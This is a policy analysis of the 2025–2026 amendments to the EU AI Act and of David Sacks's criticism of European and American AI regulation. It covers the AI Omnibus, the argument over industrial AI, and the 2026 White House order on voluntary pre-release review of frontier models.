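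European leaders had their own reasons for adopting simpler regulation. France, Germany and Italy had worried about competitiveness while the act was still being negotiated. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended simpler regulation in a report on Europe's weak growth, and von der Leyen built much of her second-term program around it. Csernatoni (2025) objected to this remedy in *The EU's AI Power Play*, arguing that fragmented markets, scarce venture capital and dependence on foreign cloud companies held European AI back far more than regulation did.

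Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so Poland proposed pausing the act until they existed. DLA Piper expected EU ministers to discuss the idea in June 2025. On 3 July, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked in a letter for a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. RANE listed Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral among the organizations behind the letter.

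The Commission said the next day that it would keep to the legal timetable. It had by then rejected calls for a general pause from both Washington and some of Europe's largest companies. But according to Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen indicated that any delay to the high-risk rules would depend partly on whether the standards were ready.

The guidance and standards were not ready, and in November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which set only the latest dates on which the high-risk rules could begin. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, the delay was needed to allow time to prepare guidance and standards.

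With the timetable largely agreed, the hardest negotiations were about AI in industrial products. Parliament wanted to leave more of these products to existing product-safety laws, the member states' negotiators resisted, and talks broke down in April 2026. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* described German pressure for relief. Chancellor Friedrich Merz supported looser rules for industrial AI, and a Siemens spokesperson called for an end to "double regulation". Social Democrats in the German parliament urged their European colleagues to oppose the changes, warning that they would help foreign companies more than European ones.

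The May agreement gave industry part of what it wanted. Machinery containing AI would have to follow only the safety rules for machinery, and the Commission would add further safeguards, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Some exemptions for small companies would extend to somewhat larger ones. The AI Office would supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would give Brussels more direct oversight of products such as ChatGPT. Parliament approved the law on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June.

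The changes fit the European causes better than the American demands. The April letter was mainly about general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left the duties for those models in place. It postponed the rules that lacked standards, and Germany had requested the special treatment for machinery. The delay gave Washington part of the pause it had asked for and gave American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe more time, but there is no public sign that the Commission acted because Washington had asked.

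American influence probably worked more through competition than through diplomacy. A news report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* traces the EU's simplification drive to businesses' complaints that red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. It also cites critics who saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". However, many of the companies asking for relief were European, and the largest American developers remained subject to the rules they had most wanted to change.

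The amendment did not end the European argument over the act. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry thought the wider effort to simplify digital rules was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the act too demanding and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU had mostly given itself more time.

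## Sacks's criticism of European rules and the replies to it

Sacks talked about Europe mostly on podcasts, on television and at conferences. He usually cited it as a warning in arguments about American law, so his main targets were state legislatures and American AI companies.

### What Sacks said about Europe

Sacks's longest discussion of European rules is a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted on 3 November 2025. He said that when Europeans talk about AI leadership, they mean "taking the lead in defining the regulations", according to the machine-made transcript in StationLM's *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future* (2026). One of the hosts then seems to have mocked a new EU growth fund, saying that Europeans do everything they can to strangle young companies and later give money to the survivors. Sacks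 answered with Ronald Reagan's line about governments that tax whatever moves, regulate it if it keeps moving and subsidize it once it stops, and said Europe was "definitely at the subsidize it stage".

That autumn, Sacks said on his podcast, All-In, that separate AI rules in every American state were "maybe even worse than the EU". According to MeriTalk, he said the EU had at least tried to settle on one authority: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one."

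At Davos in January 2026, in a session that All-In released, Sacks complained that European regulators saw themselves as the main characters. He said regulators were only "the supporting players" and "the main characters always have to be the entrepreneurs".

Kratsios, also at Davos, said that the AI Act was passed before ChatGPT existed. In fact, the Commission had only proposed it by then, and the EU adopted it in 2024, after adding duties for general-purpose models. His point holds better for the act's risk tiers, which date from the original proposal.

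### Startups and prior approval

Sacks starts by arguing that innovation comes from private companies, not governments. He credited Silicon Valley's success to permissionless innovation by young founders, backed by investors who can afford to lose their money. He said there were far fewer startups in medicine, banking and defense, where companies need approval from Washington.

In his view, officials create approvals for particular reasons, but the reasons soon stop mattering. Approval then depends on how well a company's government affairs team can deal with the bureaucracy, and large companies are better at this. Delay makes the problem worse. Sacks said new models appeared every three or four months, while some applications for chip export licenses had waited two years.

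Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect its position. He said a lawyer had heard Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admit at a talk that transparency laws such as California's SB 53 were a step towards federal approval of new models. This account is secondhand, and Sacks himself said that Anthropic denied the accusation. One host of the interview said his firm was investing aggressively in new model companies, so the hosts had a financial interest in rules that favor newcomers. Sacks also had one, as a partner at Craft Ventures.

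The concern is reasonable, because a fixed compliance cost burdens a small company more than a large one. But the AI Act mostly avoids the system Sacks described. It does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a license before release. Its strictest duties for these models begin at a level of computing power that a small startup is unlikely to reach, and most AI systems carry no new duties.

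His objection applies better to high-risk uses, since a small company that sells hiring software will have to complete its paperwork before the first sale. Nobody can measure the cost yet because these rules have not taken effect.

Meta and Google were among the companies that complained about the code of practice, which also counts against the claim that regulation protects the largest companies. But they may have preferred to avoid the cost altogether, even if it would have hurt smaller rivals more.

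### Why Europe lags behind

The AI Act came too late to explain most of Europe's lag. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only three months when Sacks gave the interview, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Investors may have held back because they expected strict rules, and older privacy laws may have done some harm. But the causes Csernatoni stressed, such as scarce venture capital and fragmented markets, are much older. Draghi also blamed high energy prices in his report.

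Sacks himself named fragmentation as one reason Europe could not compete on the internet. Before the EU, he said, a startup that won its home market still faced 30 other regulatory regimes. This is slightly inaccurate, because the EU was founded in 1993, before most people were online, but national rules continued to differ after that. If those differences were the problem, common European rules should be part of the solution.

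He wanted the same remedy at home, a single federal standard in place of state laws. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the United States could lose the AI race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Two months earlier he had put the number of bills under consideration at 1,200, of which just over 100 had passed.

The AI Act sets common rules for 27 countries, roughly as Sacks wanted Congress to do for the 50 states. His disagreement with the EU is therefore about how much a common law should demand. He warned that some supporters of a federal standard wanted to apply the "most onerous version" of the state laws to the whole country, and he would presumably have considered the AI Act similarly onerous.

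### The race with China

Sacks thought that slower releases would let China take the lead in AI. In June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

Sacks said Biden's officials had assumed that China was far behind and would copy any American restrictions. He thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had disproved the first assumption with the model it launched in early 2025. He added that Huawei had made up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system.

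He also rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which some people cited in arguing for an international agency like the one for atomic energy. He said such a body would centralize control and "anoint two or three winners". Kratsios had made a similar argument against centralized control at the Security Council six weeks earlier.

This reasoning is weaker against the AI Act than against rules that bind only American companies. The act applies to any developer that sells in Europe, including Chinese ones, so it gives China no legal advantage there. Deregulation in the US does not free American companies from it either. Anu Bradford, describing the Brussels effect, argues that companies that want European customers have to meet EU rules, and that making one product for every market is often cheaper than making several.

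Bradford's argument also gives Sacks some support. If an American developer delays a model worldwide to comply with EU rules, a Chinese rival that stays out of Europe could gain market share elsewhere. How often this happens would depend on what the rules require. Safety tests and records of training material concern the model itself, so the work affects every market, but a developer can show only European users a notice that they are talking to a chatbot.

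### Exports and market share

Sacks believes the country whose technology has the most users and developers will win the AI race. He said that sales to China were a complicated question but that sales to the rest of the world should be easy. He blamed Biden's limits on chip exports for pushing Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates towards Huawei.

A July 2025 order turned this idea into a program. Companies propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for sectors such as health and farming, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The Commerce Department selects proposals for loans, guarantees and technical help. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes how Kratsios promoted American technology to Asian and Pacific governments in 2025 and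 linked open models, which users can run and adapt themselves, to national sovereignty and privacy.

But the United States can hardly give up the European market if it wants the largest possible market share. That gives American companies a reason to accept EU rules even when the US government dislikes them, and most of the large developers signed the EU's code of practice.

The US government itself then interrupted foreign access to American models. In summer 2026, after Anthropic decided to widen access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and shut the models down, according to Londoño (2026) in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Fable returned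 weeks later with new restrictions. The episode gave foreign customers a reason unrelated to European regulation to doubt that American suppliers were dependable.

### Censorship and surveillance

Sacks worried most about government control of information. He told Andreessen Horowitz that the biggest risk of AI was a world like that of George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. He feared that officials would pressure companies to build political bias into systems that people increasingly rely on for information. He also thought AI assistants would be ideal tools for surveillance because they would know a great deal about their users.

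Sacks's main example of bias was Google's Gemini, which had produced the image of a black George Washington that Vance also cited in Paris. Sacks expected state laws against algorithmic discrimination to cause the same kind of bias. He argued that Colorado's law would force developers to alter accurate answers that might disadvantage a protected group. MeriTalk described the law as limited to high-risk AI, which would exclude most ordinary chatbot answers.

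Laws on AI can also restrict surveillance. The AI Act, for example, bans social scoring and the bulk scraping of facial images. Sacks's fear is a good reason to limit how officials use AI, but repealing these bans would not help.

His fear applies more directly to a government that decides which models companies may release. Londoño, criticizing American policy after Sacks had left the White House, warned that officials could use such a power to punish companies they disliked. He saw particular risks for speech because people use AI to write and create.

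### The 2026 order on sharing models before release

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it could find weaknesses in software. According to Just Security, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

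The White House instead drafted a voluntary system in which companies could submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support, according to Fortune (2026). On 21 May, Trump called off the signing about three hours before it was due to take place, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks had left his White House post two months earlier, but he telephoned the president that morning, and one official told Lawfare that he "derailed it". Fortune reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also led the push against the draft. The account of the call relies on an unnamed official, but it is stronger evidence of Sacks's personal influence than anything connecting him to the Paris refusal or the April letter.

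On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which cut the period to the 30 days before a developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) called the order a shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

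Sacks welcomed the shorter period as a "game changer" in a post reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), because companies could take part without delaying releases. He added that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, but the clause is narrower. Under it, this section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but officials can still use other powers, as the export controls on Anthropic soon showed.

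On 8 June Sacks told Fox Business that an "FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose the race with China. He accepted that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to evidence of other problems. But he compared the wider alarm about AI to a "moral panic".

By July, Londoño considered the voluntary process "a licensing system in disguise" because companies that declined could expect retaliation. He also cited a reported White House request that had delayed an OpenAI model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed another model, Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

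The administration finalized the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it while open-source developers were mostly left out. The system Sacks had endorsed thus gave established companies the kind of advantage he had warned about.

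*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure were enough to discipline developers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption or an approval process. Europe was also relying more on liability. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was at fault. The EU keeps the AI Act as well, because liability compensates people only after an injury and may not deter a harm too large for any company to pay for.

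Virkkunen told Axios that month that the EU was working on its own plan for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access. The EU was also discussing the subject with the G7. She thought the United States was arriving at many of the same safeguards by other means. The two governments did have similar concerns about the most advanced models, but their legal methods were still far apart. The EU had published binding duties backed by fines, while the American review was voluntary, secret and mainly about cybersecurity. Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them when he promoted a further order and an industry accord on 29 September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).
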